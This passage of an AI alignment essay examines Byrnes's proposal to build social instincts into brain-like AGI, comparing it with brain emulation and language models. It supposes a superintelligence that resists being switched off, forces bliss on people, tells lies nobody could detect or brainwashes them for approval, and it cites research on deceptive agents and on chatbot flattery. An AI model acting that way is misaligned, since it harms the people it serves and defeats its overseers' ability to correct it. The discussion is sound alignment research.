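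The effect is large, but it may not be what most people mean by honesty. The training makes the model treat a question about Bob like a question about itself, and it would send itself to the expensive object. That answer happens to be honest because Bob wants the expensive object too. If Bob were looking for the way out, a model that confused his aims with its own might still send him to the jewels. Carauleanu and colleagues tested whether the models could tell Bob's beliefs from their own, and the largest model scored 95% and the others 100%. But the test covered where Bob thought an object was, not what he wanted. A caring person might also prefer to mislead a burglar, so the honesty test is a poor measure of kindness.

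Byrnes argues that learning soon undoes empathy by default, which is another problem for a brain-like AGI because it would keep learning throughout its life. If it gained something by deceiving Bob, it would have a reason to make its representations of Bob and itself more distinct again, and the designers would have to keep making them more similar. Experiments on language models that stop learning after training don't test this.

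A second experiment by the same team came closer. A blue agent that knew which of two landmarks was the real goal earned extra reward for luring a red agent to the fake one. With that reward still in place, the researchers trained the blue agent for another 10,000 episodes to process situations similarly whether or not the red agent was present. It ended up behaving much more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive. However, this overlap training also included a term that kept the agent's movements close to its old ones, and the experiment doesn't show whether the blue agent would have gone back to luring if the overlap training had stopped while the reward continued.

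The same team could also tell deceptive agents from honest ones by measuring overlap. They classified about 94% correctly when they averaged over 100 to 500 episodes of behaviour, and made no mistakes with more than 500. Such a measure might be useful for checking a social-instinct AGI, even if training on it proved fragile. So far, it has been tested on only two kinds of agent in one small game.

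### The gap between these agents and an AGI

No trial has yet combined a general learner with a social reward. The language models can discuss almost any subject, but their overlap training gave them no reward that depended on anyone's welfare. The agents that had such a reward were tiny. Zhao and colleagues' network has about 16,000 parameters and chooses between moves on a grid. Such agents can't form the rich concepts of other people that make the symbol grounding problem hard, so their designers could supply a colour or five numbers in place of a face.

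Those they cared for were equally simple. The hungry partner was a few lines of code, and Bob was a name in a prompt. A real person may hide pain, ask for something that will hurt them, or want to be left alone. A machine gets no practice with these situations from a reward for raising someone's energy level.

The trials also changed the circumstances very little. The researchers moved the goals around the grid or rewrote a story about burglars, and the smallest language model failed even when the burglary became a treasure hunt. Nobody gave a helpful agent a new ability, such as changing its partner's expression directly, to see whether it would stay helpful. In Yoshida and Man's simplest task, the possessor had complete power over its partner, which couldn't act at all, and it still shared its food, but its only options were to eat or to share.

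## Would such a system care about people as an emulated person might?

An emulation would begin as an adult. If a 55-year-old nurse agreed to a scan, whoever decided whether to run the emulation would have thirty years of evidence about her. Her colleagues could describe how she treats difficult patients, and her former husband how she behaved during the divorce. An accurate copy would care about patients for the same reasons she does, and nobody would need to know those reasons to make the copy.

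The copy would also have traits nobody wanted. It might put her children ahead of everyone else's. It would have her politics, her grudges and any weakness she had never had the chance to act on. Developers couldn't easily remove these traits, because she learned them and they are spread across unlabelled connections in her cortex.

A social-instinct AGI would have no children to favour and no grudges, but it would also have no past behaviour to judge it by. When its makers first switched it on, it wouldn't care about anyone, because it wouldn't yet know that other people existed. Its reward function would make some experiences good and others bad, and its character would develop from what it learned from them, so its makers would have to judge that character before it had formed.

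### "If humans can"

Byrnes's main argument for the proposal is that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too. If humans can't, he says, we are doomed whatever we build. He also thinks people do ethics by combining an ability to reason with social instincts, which he considers the source of every "ought". If this combination can produce moral progress in humans, he argues, it can also do so in an artificial mind that has both.

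This shows only that a good outcome is possible. Humans can also bring about a terrible future, so human-like AGIs presumably can too. Human successes have depended on more than good motives. People live among others of roughly equal strength, they grow old and die, and their successors can undo some of their mistakes.

Byrnes observed that people already leave the future to a next generation whose choices they can't predict, and that they generally feel good about it. One critic replied that this has been acceptable only because no generation could do anything irreversible, such as locking in its own values forever, and that AI will soon change this. Byrnes didn't deny this, and he expects one AGI to end up far more powerful than everyone else. He agrees that this would be bad and says he is looking for the least bad option.

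The critic also gave a counterexample that would apply even to AGIs with perfectly human instincts. Perhaps people who reflected for long enough would decide to be selfish and cooperate only with those strong enough to be worth it. AGIs that reasoned the same way would reach the same conclusion about themselves, and so would cooperate with each other and leave humans out.

Byrnes finds it hard to believe that reflection would lead him to stop valuing friendship and compassion. He says cooperation needs only a calculation of costs and benefits, but he would still think a universe without friendship and compassion was a bad one. He accepts that an AGI's compassion might be directed at people, other AIs or teddy bears, and that designers would have to think hard about this. An emulation has an advantage here. It would remember being human and already love particular people, and those loyalties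 would attach it to humanity even though they also make it biased.

### What "sufficiently human-like" has to cover

There are two ways to argue that a social-instinct AGI would behave well. The easy way is to say it falls within the human range in every respect, so whatever we observe about people will also be true of it. The hard way is to work out how instincts and experience combine to form a person's moral intuitions, and then design a machine in which they combine well. Byrnes says the hard argument needs a textbook that nobody has written.

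A perfect emulation could come close to satisfying the easy argument, at least at first, but Byrnes is sure that a social-instinct AGI won't. It is unlikely to grow up in a human body among other humans, and its makers will probably copy the drives incompletely. He suggests that researchers might realistically hope to understand the 20% of the circuitry that produces 80% of human social behaviour.

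The machine might also have ten times as many artificial neurons as a human brain has neurons. Byrnes sees no obvious connection between intelligence and goodness in people. He considers the mathematician Emmy Noether brilliant and, as far as he can tell, good, but he despises William Shockley, who was also brilliant and shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor. Even if humans showed a clear pattern, he would hesitate to extend it to a much larger mind.

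### The same instincts in kind and cruel people

If Byrnes is right about the brain, most cruel people have roughly the same social instincts as kind people. They might differ in how strong each instinct is or in what has happened to them. Byrnes reviews the evidence from twin and adoption studies in his essay *Heritability* (2025).

Researchers commonly divide the differences between people into parts that go with genes, with the surroundings that siblings share, and with everything else. The first part is the heritability, which is roughly twice the gap between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins. Similar formulas give the other two:

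shared surroundings ≈ 2 × correlation between fraternal twins − correlation between identical twins

everything else ≈ 1 − correlation between identical twins

If identical twins correlate at 0.5 on a trait and fraternal twins at 0.25, genes account for 50% of the differences, shared surroundings for none and everything else for 50%. According to Byrnes, this is roughly what studies find for most adult traits in developed countries. Adoption studies also often find that the shared home has almost no effect. Whether someone's adoptive parents divorced, or had problems with anger and drugs, does little to predict how anxious or happy that person will be as an adult.

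Concern for others seems to follow a similar pattern. Knafo and colleagues followed young twins in Colorado and found that genes influenced empathy more as the twins grew older, while their shared home influenced it less. In twin studies covering a wider range of ages, the estimated heritability of emotional empathy is about 48%.

According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025), twin studies put heritability at 50% or more for most traits, while studies that look for the genes themselves find roughly 10% to 20%. Byrnes thinks that for personality, most of this gap exists because genes act in combination. Fraternal twins share about half of their genes but only about a quarter of their pairs of genes, so an effect that requires two particular genes together makes them much less alike than identical twins.

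Suppose half the differences in a trait came from such pairs of genes and half from luck. Identical twins would correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins at 0.125. The formulas would then give 75% for genes and −25% for shared surroundings, which is impossible. So when a twin study finds that the home has no effect, combinations of genes may be masking a real effect.

The effect of one social drive may depend on the strength of the others. A strong wish for approval, for example, might make someone considerate if they have a lot of sympathy but manipulative if they have little. If so, a developer who adjusts one drive at a time could miss the good combinations.

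Identical twins are the closest natural equivalent to two machines with the same reward function, and most of them also grow up in the same home. Suppose kindness follows a bell curve and identical twins correlate at 0.5. If a woman is kinder than about 98% of people, her twin will probably be kinder than average too, but only about half as far above it, with roughly a one in eight chance of being less kind than the average person. Developers who copied a kind person's drives exactly, and even her upbringing, would face much the same uncertainty about how kind the AI would be. An accurate emulation of the woman herself would avoid that uncertainty.

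This calculation probably overstates the gamble. Part of the difference between twins is measurement error, since people answer questionnaires differently from day to day. Another part is biological, and Byrnes cites a study that found about 360 new mutations separating the average pair of identical twins. Developers could copy code without mutations. They could also train the machine many times and keep the version that behaved best, although Byrnes doubts that tests in a closed environment would be enough to show that it was safe.

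### Children raised without care

Twin and adoption studies mostly compare fairly ordinary homes. The best evidence from outside that range comes from Romania, where many infants lived in state institutions in the 1980s. *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure* describes children who were often malnourished, spent their days confined to cots without toys, and had very little human contact. After the government fell in 1989, British families adopted some of them.

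Researchers can learn more from these adoptions than from most studies of neglect. *Do natural experiments have an important future* explains that the children had entered the institutions very early in life, so their difficulties can't have been why they were placed there. It adds that almost none left before 1989, so families hadn't already taken out the healthiest children.

*Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 165 of these adoptees, who had spent one to 43 months in the institutions, with an average of 12.5. Those who left within six months did about as well as 52 children adopted within Britain, while those who stayed longer did much worse. In *The adult outcome of childhood quasi‐autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation*, 26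 of the 101 children with more than six months of deprivation had marked autistic features.

The researchers initially thought these features were fading, but they lasted into young adulthood, even though most of the adoptive homes were good. Some adoptees also had lasting problems with attention. Others were overly friendly, intrusive and unaware of social boundaries, as though they still wanted contact but hadn't learned when it was welcome. Cognitive impairment, however, did not persist into adulthood, according to *Do natural experiments have an important future*, so adoptees can evidently recover intellectually without recovering socially.

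This suggests that a social-instinct AGI with the right drives could still develop a badly damaged character if its early experience were poor enough. But hunger and lack of stimulation can harm a growing brain in ways that may have no equivalent in a computer. These studies also measured autistic features and attention more than kindness, and 75 of the 101 children who had spent over six months in the institutions did not develop the autistic pattern.

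*Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* (Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 22 studies of callous traits in people who had lived in institutions, foster care or similar arrangements. Callous traits were higher on average in this group, but the cause is hard to establish because many of the children had suffered abuse before entering care. The review distinguishes children whose emotional responses are weak for largely genetic reasons from children who react strongly but have learned to switch off their feelings after abuse or neglect.

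The children in the second group seem to have been able to feel for others and to have learned to suppress that feeling because it was too painful. A machine that finds people's suffering unpleasant could learn the same habit, so Byrnes would add a small reward for paying attention to people.

Better care can help children even after a bad start. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, researchers randomly assigned children from institutions to high-quality foster care or to the usual care. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* found that the fostered children were less irritable at 16. Because the assignment was random, the foster care probably caused the difference.

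The Romanian results are consistent with the twin studies. Among children who get ordinary care, differences between homes may have little effect on what they are like as adults, but care below some minimum can have severe effects. Nobody knows what the minimum would be for a machine, or whether a training programme that looked adequate to its designers would meet it.

### Why a loving family isn't enough

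Byrnes argues that raising an AI with affection, a popular suggestion for avoiding the neuroscience, works only if the AI is built to respond to affection. Affection did not make home-raised chimpanzees safe, for example.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, made the same point about children. When a child becomes kind because her parents are kind, evolved machinery turns their kindness into hers. A machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would learn about families from a loving childhood, but its goal would not change. Someone would have to design the machine to respond to love with kindness, and Yudkowsky thought it would be easier to program it to be kind unconditionally.

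Byrnes also points out that parents often succeed in shaping how a child behaves at home, but the child may grow up, move to a distant city and find that other habits suit her better. A brain-like AGI would keep learning in the same way. After enough time in the real world, it would settle into whatever behaviour its reward function favoured there, and its early lessons might have little lasting effect.

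He considers this only a starting point, since people raised in different cultures do keep different ideas of a good life. An AGI might also do something irreversible before its early lessons wore off, or rewrite its own code to make them permanent. Its childhood could therefore matter a great deal, even if it shaped only the AGI's first few actions.

Giving the system a human childhood would also be slow. Byrnes estimates that computer chips operate about ten million times faster than neurons. Even if a machine kept only a thousandth of that advantage, it would run 10,000 times faster than a brain. His more cautious guess is a factor of 1,000, which would let a machine have 20 years of experience in about a week, though he says the true figure could be much lower or higher. If its developers also required 5,000 hours of live conversation, that would take about seven months without a break.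 A rival that left out the conversation could train some 30 versions in that time.

Developers could shorten the wait by letting many copies talk to different people and then merging what they had learned. Byrnes would rather the machine learn mostly from videos of people, which it could watch at high speed. He thinks Western parents overestimate how much children learn from direct instruction and underestimate how much they learn by watching. But he doubts developers could leave out interaction altogether. The Romanian evidence supports him, because video can't respond to the learner, and responsive adults were among the many things those institutions lacked.

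Byrnes thinks that raising a machine in a loving family, as Jilk and colleagues proposed, would probably work if the machine already had human-like instincts, but he doubts that it is necessary or practical. He also says it is too early to choose an upbringing, because no one yet understands the instincts it would have to work with.

### What a theory of personality would add

Byrnes wants to know how some people came to make the future better and others worse. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he compares genes to an AGI's source code and an adult's character to the trained model. He plans to search personality research to learn how genes lead to adult character through drives of different strengths.

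If it succeeded, developers could begin to predict a machine's character from its settings. They might learn, for instance, which combination of drives tends to produce an AI that sincerely wants the truth instead of saying what others want to hear, or one that respects people's wishes instead of overriding them. They could then aim for a particular personality rather than just hope for an average one. Byrnes would like an AGI with the temperament of a stubborn, truth-seeking nerd, which he admits is close to his own.

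Personality research may not be able to provide this. Two people can give the same answers on a questionnaire for different reasons, so many combinations of drives might fit the same data. Byrnes accepts that genetic studies of a trait rarely lead directly to its mechanism. A theory that worked for people would also be of little help with settings that no human has, such as sympathy with no capacity for spite. He is considering one such setting for the machine.

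### How far could anyone trust an emulation?

So far the emulation seems to have the advantage, because its makers can choose someone whose character has already formed. But the 2026 assessment that advised against investing in emulation before AGI also describes the case for emulation's safety as weak. It expresses doubt that an emulated person would be more trustworthy than an AI that developers had designed, tested and inspected.

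A record is useful only if the copy goes on behaving like the original. Most attempts so far have frozen the strengths of connections between neurons, so the simulated brain can't learn or form memories. According to the assessment, such a copy would probably behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. To do so for longer, it would need to include the rules for how a brain changes over hours and days, which researchers understand much less well.

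Slightly wrong rules might change an emulated person as years of taking a drug can, leaving her recognisable but with different emotions, learning and personality. Antidepressants and lack of sleep alter people's feelings or memory by changing the brain's chemistry, so small errors could matter. According to the assessment, it is quite possible that the emulation would be effectively drunk or insane. The nurse's thirty years of good conduct would then no longer be evidence of how her emulation would behave.

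Even a perfect copy would face situations that no human record covers. The nurse would learn that the scan had killed her body, that she was running in a data centre, and perhaps that there were several of her. If developers tried to make her more intelligent, they would change her brain far more than any drug does. Byrnes agrees that emulations would keep some of the dangers of a social-instinct AGI, including those that come with great power over other people.

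Testing would be expensive too. The assessment estimates that one emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour to run, at no more than about five times human speed, so observing a year of its life would cost at least $70 million. The author worked out these rough figures with the help of an AI model, and better methods could lower them.

This changes the standard for judging a social-instinct AGI. An emulation would still have the advantage of starting with a conscience, love for particular people and the compassion that Bostrom valued. But a developer couldn't be sure that these traits would survive the copying or the strange life that followed, and might not know how to repair them if they didn't. The builders of a social-instinct AGI would at least have a reward function they could read and change. If training was as fast as Byrnes expects, they could also start again with different settings.

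The gap between copying social instincts and emulating a whole person therefore narrows, mainly because a realistic emulation is less reassuring than an ideal one. The assessment gives no new reason to expect copied drives to grow into a good character.

### Could imitation do the same job?

Language models can learn about human values without a scanned brain or a map of the hypothalamus, because much of their training text is about what people want, what hurts them and how a decent person would respond. The 2026 assessment argues that these models already represent human values in such detail that an emulation might add little as a reference.

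The case for relying on imitation is practical. If a language model can predict what a kind nurse would do, and training reliably makes it do that, patients receive the same help whether or not the model feels anything. Developers can run the model through thousands of tests, examine its internal activity while it answers, and retrain it. Unlike brain-like AGI and human emulation, language models already exist, so researchers can find many of their faults now.

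The case for a drive is that knowing what a kind person would do isn't a reason to do it. A con artist knows too, and uses that knowledge to win trust. This may not matter while a model is only imitating kind people. But companies now also train models with rewards for completing tasks. If kindness gets in the way of a task and the reward function gives it no weight, this training will tend to remove it.

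This problem would be worse in a brain-like AGI, which would learn from rewards throughout its life. Developers could teach it kind behaviour by having it imitate people, but the habit would last only as long as the rewards supported it. Sympathy Reward would give it a reason to keep looking for ways to help, including in situations that no text describes.

Byrnes also doubts that imitation can take a model far beyond what people have already written. Small groups of people have invented languages, and humanity worked out science and philosophy without existing texts to copy. He wouldn't trust a language model to make moral progress of that kind, though he thinks a machine with human-like reasoning and instincts might. His critic isn't sure that machine would either, because we know that some humans can do philosophy well but not what makes them able to. Developers might therefore leave out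 whatever that is without noticing.

The choice between imitating human text and building in a social drive depends partly on how future AI learns. If the most capable systems continue to get most of their behaviour from human text, careful imitation may be enough for many purposes. The more they learn from the results of their own actions, the more their concern for people will depend on what their developers reward. A developer could also use both methods, training a machine on text to teach it what helps people and giving it a social drive so that it wants to help.

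| | Emulation of a person | Social-instinct AGI | Language model trained on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of caring** | That person's drives, memories and conscience | Copied drives, plus whatever the machine learns from experience | Imitation of people who care, plus later training |
| **What developers can test beforehand** | The person's record; the copy itself only at great expense | Parts of the circuit in animals and simple agents; the character only after training | The finished model, in thousands of situations, along with its internal activity |
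| **What developers can edit** | Very little with precision, because nobody can read what the person has learned | The strength of each drive, whom it applies to, and the machine's upbringing | The training text, later rewards and instructions |
| **What it inherits unwanted** | One person's grudges, biases and untested weaknesses | Side effects of the copied drives, such as a craving for approval | The cruelty, prejudice and deceit in human writing |

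## What could go wrong once the system is more powerful than people?

An ordinary kind person can do only so much harm, because other people can refuse her help, criticise her and stop her. They couldn't do this to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI could become one soon after somebody builds it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he describes several ways copied drives might then fail. He writes much of it as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist, because he spent a long time going back and forth between the two views himself.

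### Happiness by force

Sympathy Reward depends on how good other people seem to feel, not on how they came to feel that way. If a superintelligence had no other motive, it could get more reward by strapping everyone to a table with a heroin drip than by letting them live as they chose. It might replace people with "hedonium", a hypothetical form of matter that feels as much pleasure as possible. It would also resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it couldn't make anybody happy while off.

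People feel a weaker version of this pull. According to *Social drives 1*, sympathy gives us some reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, or to rescue someone from a struggle they find meaningful. Byrnes thinks most of us don't do these things because Approval Reward counteracts this motive. The friend would be appalled to find out, and even imagining their reaction is unpleasant. In time, people come to take pride in respecting what others want.

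The illustrative formula for Byrnes's circuit, which multiplies friend value, arousal and inferred pleasure, shows how the two rewards might compete. Suppose a good friend (0.8) is having a fairly pleasant evening (0.3) and arousal is 0.5. The sympathy reward is 0.12. On a heroin drip, the friend's pleasure would rise to 1 and the reward to 0.4. But if the machine also imagines how the friend would react to the plan today (−0.9), the drip's total falls by 0.36 to 0.04, below the ordinary evening's 0.12. If the designers had given sympathy twice the weight, the drip would score 0.44 and the evening 0.24. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the right ones.

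The pessimist suspects that sympathy would eventually win out over respect for norms, whatever the settings. A machine that wanted everyone to be blissful and also wanted to follow society's norms might gradually shift those norms, perhaps without intending to, until people welcomed a drip that kept them blissful. The optimist replies that a machine that cared about norms would notice what it was doing and object. On this view, human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single powerful machine could look ahead.

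The pessimist calls this cheating, because pride was supposed to be safe on the grounds that it concerns how one acts now, not some distant outcome, and the optimist has just relied on it to protect the distant future. The optimist answers that people who care about the story of their lives care about both how they behave today and what they leave behind. Byrnes thinks the problem isn't hopeless in principle, but that a badly balanced machine could still fail this way.

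### Who counts

The machine also has to care about the right beings. If it cares about too few, it may treat people the way most people treat bacteria. It could also care about too many things and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears instead of on people.

*Social drives 1* describes five ways people can fail to sympathize with someone. You may not think about him, or you may notice him without registering him as a person, for instance by focusing on a deformity instead of his face. You may see him as an enemy or as unimportant, or wrongly believe that he is fine. People drift into these when someone else's suffering is hard to bear, because each one spares them some discomfort.

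Removing spite would help only the people the machine sees as enemies. For a very powerful machine, the worst remaining problem may be that people seem unimportant to it. In Byrnes's account, arousal measures how much seems to be at stake when you notice someone, and it multiplies your sympathy. Few people could do much to help or hurt a superintelligence, so a faithful copy of this signal might leave it almost indifferent to nearly everyone. Designers could set the machine's arousal by some other rule, but that rule would depart from the human design, and human experience couldn't guide them in choosing it.

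Byrnes's real-life example of caring too much is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA because he believed it was sentient. What someone cares about can also change. A person who thinks of bees as little automatons may start caring about them after reading an essay about them or finding that all her friends care about them. A machine that learns throughout its life could similarly start or stop caring about something.

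If a machine learns sympathy from video, as Byrnes suggests, its detectors must respond to pictures of people. It would then need some way to learn that a film of a happy crowd matters less than a real one. Otherwise it could satisfy its sympathy with very little effort by making films.

One of Byrnes's readers raised a more basic objection, that humans may be instinctively kind to others in proportion to how similar those others are to them. Humans have a lot of empathy for each other, less for apes, even less for the mammals they farm, and almost none for microorganisms. A machine with that instinct would be kind to similar machines, but it might care as little about people as people do about microorganisms. The reader saw no evidence that anyone's social instincts had ever made them kind to something so different from them and so much weaker.

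Byrnes doesn't think similarity is part of the rule. Dogs can be nice to humans and goats, which look, sound and smell nothing like dogs. He suspects people like elephants because of their faces and the way they move. The face detector in the human brainstem seems to respond mostly to three dark blobs in an upside-down triangle, and it doesn't compare the face's owner with oneself. Programmers building a machine could replace this detector with an ordinary image classifier and make the machine find cockroaches adorable and kittens disgusting.

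This is a good answer to the claim that the machine would have to favour its own kind. It doesn't fully answer the worry about weakness, because a machine that detects people must still find them worth its attention. Another reader pointed out that a machine's concern might fade with distance, as people's often does, and imagined one that protected a single country's security at everyone else's expense.

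### Does decency depend on the chance of being caught?

Byrnes describes himself as unusually scrupulous about honesty. When he is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. The pessimist finds this alarming because the picture comes to mind only when getting caught seems at least faintly possible. A superintelligence could invent lies that nobody could conceivably detect, so nothing would stop it from lying. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it more than any human now can. On this view, Approval Reward produces some cooperation among people of similar power, who can catch and shame each other, but it would stop working on a machine that had no equals.

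The optimist answers that people also want approval from those who can't give it. Someone may try to live as Jesus or a cartoon character would wish, and planning to deceive a fictional character would gain him nothing. Byrnes also notices that he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind it. But disagreeing with people in public hardly bothers him when he is sure he is right, even if they will think less of him. He concludes that he mainly fears failing to be honest and correct, because he takes pride in being both.

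*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, an essay Byrnes published in March 2026, explains how this kind of pride could prevent manipulation. It builds on a distinction that the AI safety researcher Abram Demski drew in 2018. Suppose a machine wants the approval of Hugh, the scrupulous man from the earlier example, and considers giving him a drug that would make him worship the machine. If it judges plans by how Hugh will feel afterwards, it will favor the drug, but if it judges them by how Hugh would feel about the plan now, it will reject the drug because he would be horrified.

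Byrnes thinks pride works in the second way. When a man who admires Hugh thinks of a plan, he immediately imagines Hugh's reaction to it. A plan to trick Hugh might well succeed, but the man already imagines Hugh disapproving, so the plan feels bad. The man may still go ahead if other motives are stronger.

Demski saw two difficulties. A person considers several plans a second, so the real Hugh couldn't check even one machine's thoughts, and the machine would have to use an imitation of him that might be wrong. The imitation would also know only what Hugh knows, so it couldn't judge a plan that depended on physics he had never heard of. One reader asked what would correct the imagined Hugh if his approval diverged from what was good. Byrnes replied that the essay contains no plan for making AI safe. He was claiming only that a brain can work this way, because some people act on their self-image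 even when those they care about most will despise them for it.

### What power does to people

The pessimist points out that people start behaving badly when nobody can restrain them. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, since he led Singapore for about thirty years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Lee is a debatable choice because his government imprisoned political opponents without trial, some for many years.

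Experiments on honesty give the optimist some support. In a common design, participants are paid more for reporting a higher die roll, but they roll in private, so nobody can tell whether any one of them lied. In 2019 Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 such studies, with more than 44,000 participants, and found that people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. They argued that the best explanation was that people want both to be honest and to seem honest. But the sums were small, and the participants had spent their lives among people who could catch them lying.

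The evidence on power itself is less reliable. A 2006 study by Adam Galinsky and colleagues suggested that power makes people worse at seeing things as others do, but a project that repeated it at about 20 universities ten years later found no such effect. In the original study, people remembered either having power over somebody or somebody having power over them, then drew an E on their own foreheads. Of those who remembered having power, 33% drew the E so that it read correctly only from their own point of view, compared with 12% of the others. The famous Stanford prison experiment of 1971 is poor evidence because its organisers coached the guards.

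Researchers have also used wealth as a rough stand-in for power. In 2012 Paul Piff and colleagues reported that richer people behaved less ethically, for instance by cutting off other drivers. But when James Andreoni and colleagues later put misaddressed envelopes through letterboxes in a Dutch city, rich households were more likely than poor ones to send them on.

Games that give people real control over each other's money provide better evidence for the pessimist. In a 2015 study by Samuel Bendahan, John Antonakis and colleagues, 478 participants played in groups whose leaders decided everyone's pay. Leaders with more followers, or with more options, more often chose to enrich themselves at a greater cost to the group. In a second study, with 240 participants, those who had scored as more honest were less corrupt at first, but power still made them more corrupt. But in studies Katherine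 DeCelles and colleagues published in 2012, feeling powerful made people less selfish if being moral mattered a lot to how they saw themselves, and more selfish if it mattered little. Byrnes hopes for something similar from pride, though these studies were small.

None of these participants had anything like a superintelligence's power. Yudkowsky wrote in 2018 that he would be more or less happy to hand certain people the keys to the universe, and named two AI researchers he expected to give them back. Byrnes has shown the remark to many people, some of whom found it obvious and others naive. He has no strong opinion himself.

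### Why evolution would make approval feel good

Someone living in a small band of hunter-gatherers benefits from being liked, because the others will want him around and will be more willing to go along with his plans. Many of the band's norms probably exist for good reasons that he doesn't understand, so he also benefits from following them.

A perfectly rational schemer could get these benefits without wanting approval for its own sake, by fitting in whenever it helped and cheating whenever it didn't. Byrnes thinks people evolved this desire because they, and especially children, aren't such good schemers. He compares it to pain, since people who can't feel pain are often very careless about injuries, even when they know the injuries will harm them later. Someone who simply wants to be liked will sometimes follow a norm that brings him no benefit, but he doesn't have to plan ahead to get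 the benefits of fitting in.

This explanation assumes neighbours who can help or harm you. A superintelligence might not have any, and Byrnes doubts it would need a drive to make up for poor planning. Its designers could install the drive anyway, since a reward function can include things that are no use to the machine. But the human version never had to work in someone who could ignore everyone else. The machine might also be able to remove the drive from its own code. Byrnes believes a machine with the motives he has in mind would choose to keep them, but admits he hasn't thought about this very carefully.

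The drive could also fail less dramatically, as it can in human leaders. Powerful people tend to surround themselves with flunkies, partly because approval is pleasant and they can choose their company, and partly because people are especially eager to please someone important. A superintelligence could also choose whom to listen to, and it might have few honest critics.

### Two routes to pride in honesty

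Byrnes concludes that some good motives could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the machine acquires them in the right way. He distinguishes two ways to develop pride, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur.

On the "person-first" route, Bob admires people who think wine is wonderful, and he becomes proud of knowing about wine because he enjoys their approval, real or imagined.

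On the "desire-first" route, Bob loves the taste of wine. When he meets someone who talks about wine with passion, he gets excited, and the excitement turns into admiration. He then feels proud of his own expertise because the person he now admires would respect it.

Byrnes suspects that something else contributes to the desire-first route. He knows an eight-year-old who begs adults to watch him beat the boss of a video game. If Byrnes told the boy he didn't care, watched anyway and then repeated that he didn't care, the boy would beam and thank him. Byrnes used to think this happened because people mistakenly believe that others share their enthusiasms. That would be a poor foundation for a superintelligence's honesty, since a clever machine would soon correct the mistake. He now leans towards the idea that people's own pleasure leaks into their thoughts of another person, whatever they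 believe about that person. This effect might persist in a machine that knew others didn't share its enthusiasms, but he is still unsure that it exists.

As the innate basis for honesty, Byrnes would build in a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. Neither would make a machine safe by itself. Any capable machine will try to avoid confusion, because confusion interferes with its goals. The useful part is the pride that might grow from the delight in understanding. Byrnes admits that he may like the idea partly because it is familiar.

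The machine's own ability could weaken this approach. A machine that comes to admire people because their clear thinking excites it may stop admiring them once it thinks more clearly than any of them. An imagined role model might take their place, as Jesus or a cartoon character does for some people, but the machine would then have less reason to care whether real people were listening.

### Flattery

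Byrnes prefers the desire-first route because he expects the person-first route to produce an AI that flatters Hugh and learns to seem honest to him before it learns to be honest.

Chatbots provide a partial parallel. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened another reward that had limited flattery. OpenAI hadn't caught the problem in its tests, and the users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it.

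Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers also had participants discuss a personal conflict with either a flattering model or a more candid one. Those who talked to the flattering model became surer they were right and less willing to reconcile. But they rated the flattering answers as better, so an AI that learned from such ratings would learn to give bad advice.

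Byrnes's proposed machine would differ from these chatbots in several ways. Its Approval Reward would respond to what it imagines while considering a plan, not only to a finished answer, as a rating does. Its designers would choose whose approval counted, whereas the chatbots learned from large numbers of strangers. The chatbots also got most of their behaviour from human text, and nobody gave them anything like pride. Their flattery therefore supports Byrnes's fear about rewarding immediate approval, but it is little evidence of whether pride would prevent flattery. OpenAI was also able to recall its update within days, which might not be possible with a superintelligence.

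Byrnes argues that rewarding a machine for people's long-run approval doesn't help, because a powerful machine could secure that approval by brainwashing them. Making the machine proud of being helpful isn't enough either. He wants it to keep pressing an important point even after someone suggests agreeing to disagree, which most people don't consider helpful.

### Two dilemmas

However the machine develops pride, its designers must decide how long real people should keep correcting its reactions. Byrnes calls this the visceral reaction updating dilemma. The same problem arises with labelled video clips, where either continuing or stopping the updates can mislead the machine.

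The pessimist argues that the optimist's hope of making the machine's pride independent of getting caught faces a dilemma. If the machine keeps learning from the real Hugh, every lie he fails to notice will teach it that lying to him is pleasant, and a superintelligence could tell many such lies. If it stops learning from him, its imagined Hugh will become outdated and will be no guide to inventions and ideas that the real Hugh never encountered.

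Designers must choose whether to lock in the machine's deepest convictions, such as that torture is bad. Byrnes calls this the value drift dilemma. If they don't lock them in, they can't predict what the machine will want after its knowledge and technology have changed beyond recognition. If they do, they rule out moral progress, and the system may break when its understanding of the world changes.

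Byrnes kept rejecting one idea because of one side of a dilemma, then rejecting its replacement because of the other side, and began to feel that no solution could exist. He now regards both dilemmas as unavoidable and thinks humanity would face them even if AGI were impossible. He would mostly keep updating the labels and mostly leave the machine's values open to change. He also hopes that a machine with foresight would protect the values that mattered to it.

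A reader suggested a compromise in which the machine predicts where a change to itself would eventually lead. It could then refuse a change that it predicts would end in torture, without also keeping every half-formed concept it started with. The reader thought the machine would need decent values to begin with and some built-in willingness to defer to people. The suggestion therefore relies on the drives to supply the decent values.

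### An adviser that wants the truth

Byrnes's favourite design would put off some of these problems. He assumes that one group already has a powerful brain-like AGI with no concern for people, that others are close behind, and that attempts to stop the technology have failed. In that case, somebody will soon build a superintelligence that could kill everyone, unless the first group's machine helps to prevent it. A machine that safely cured cancer would be welcome but wouldn't remove this danger.

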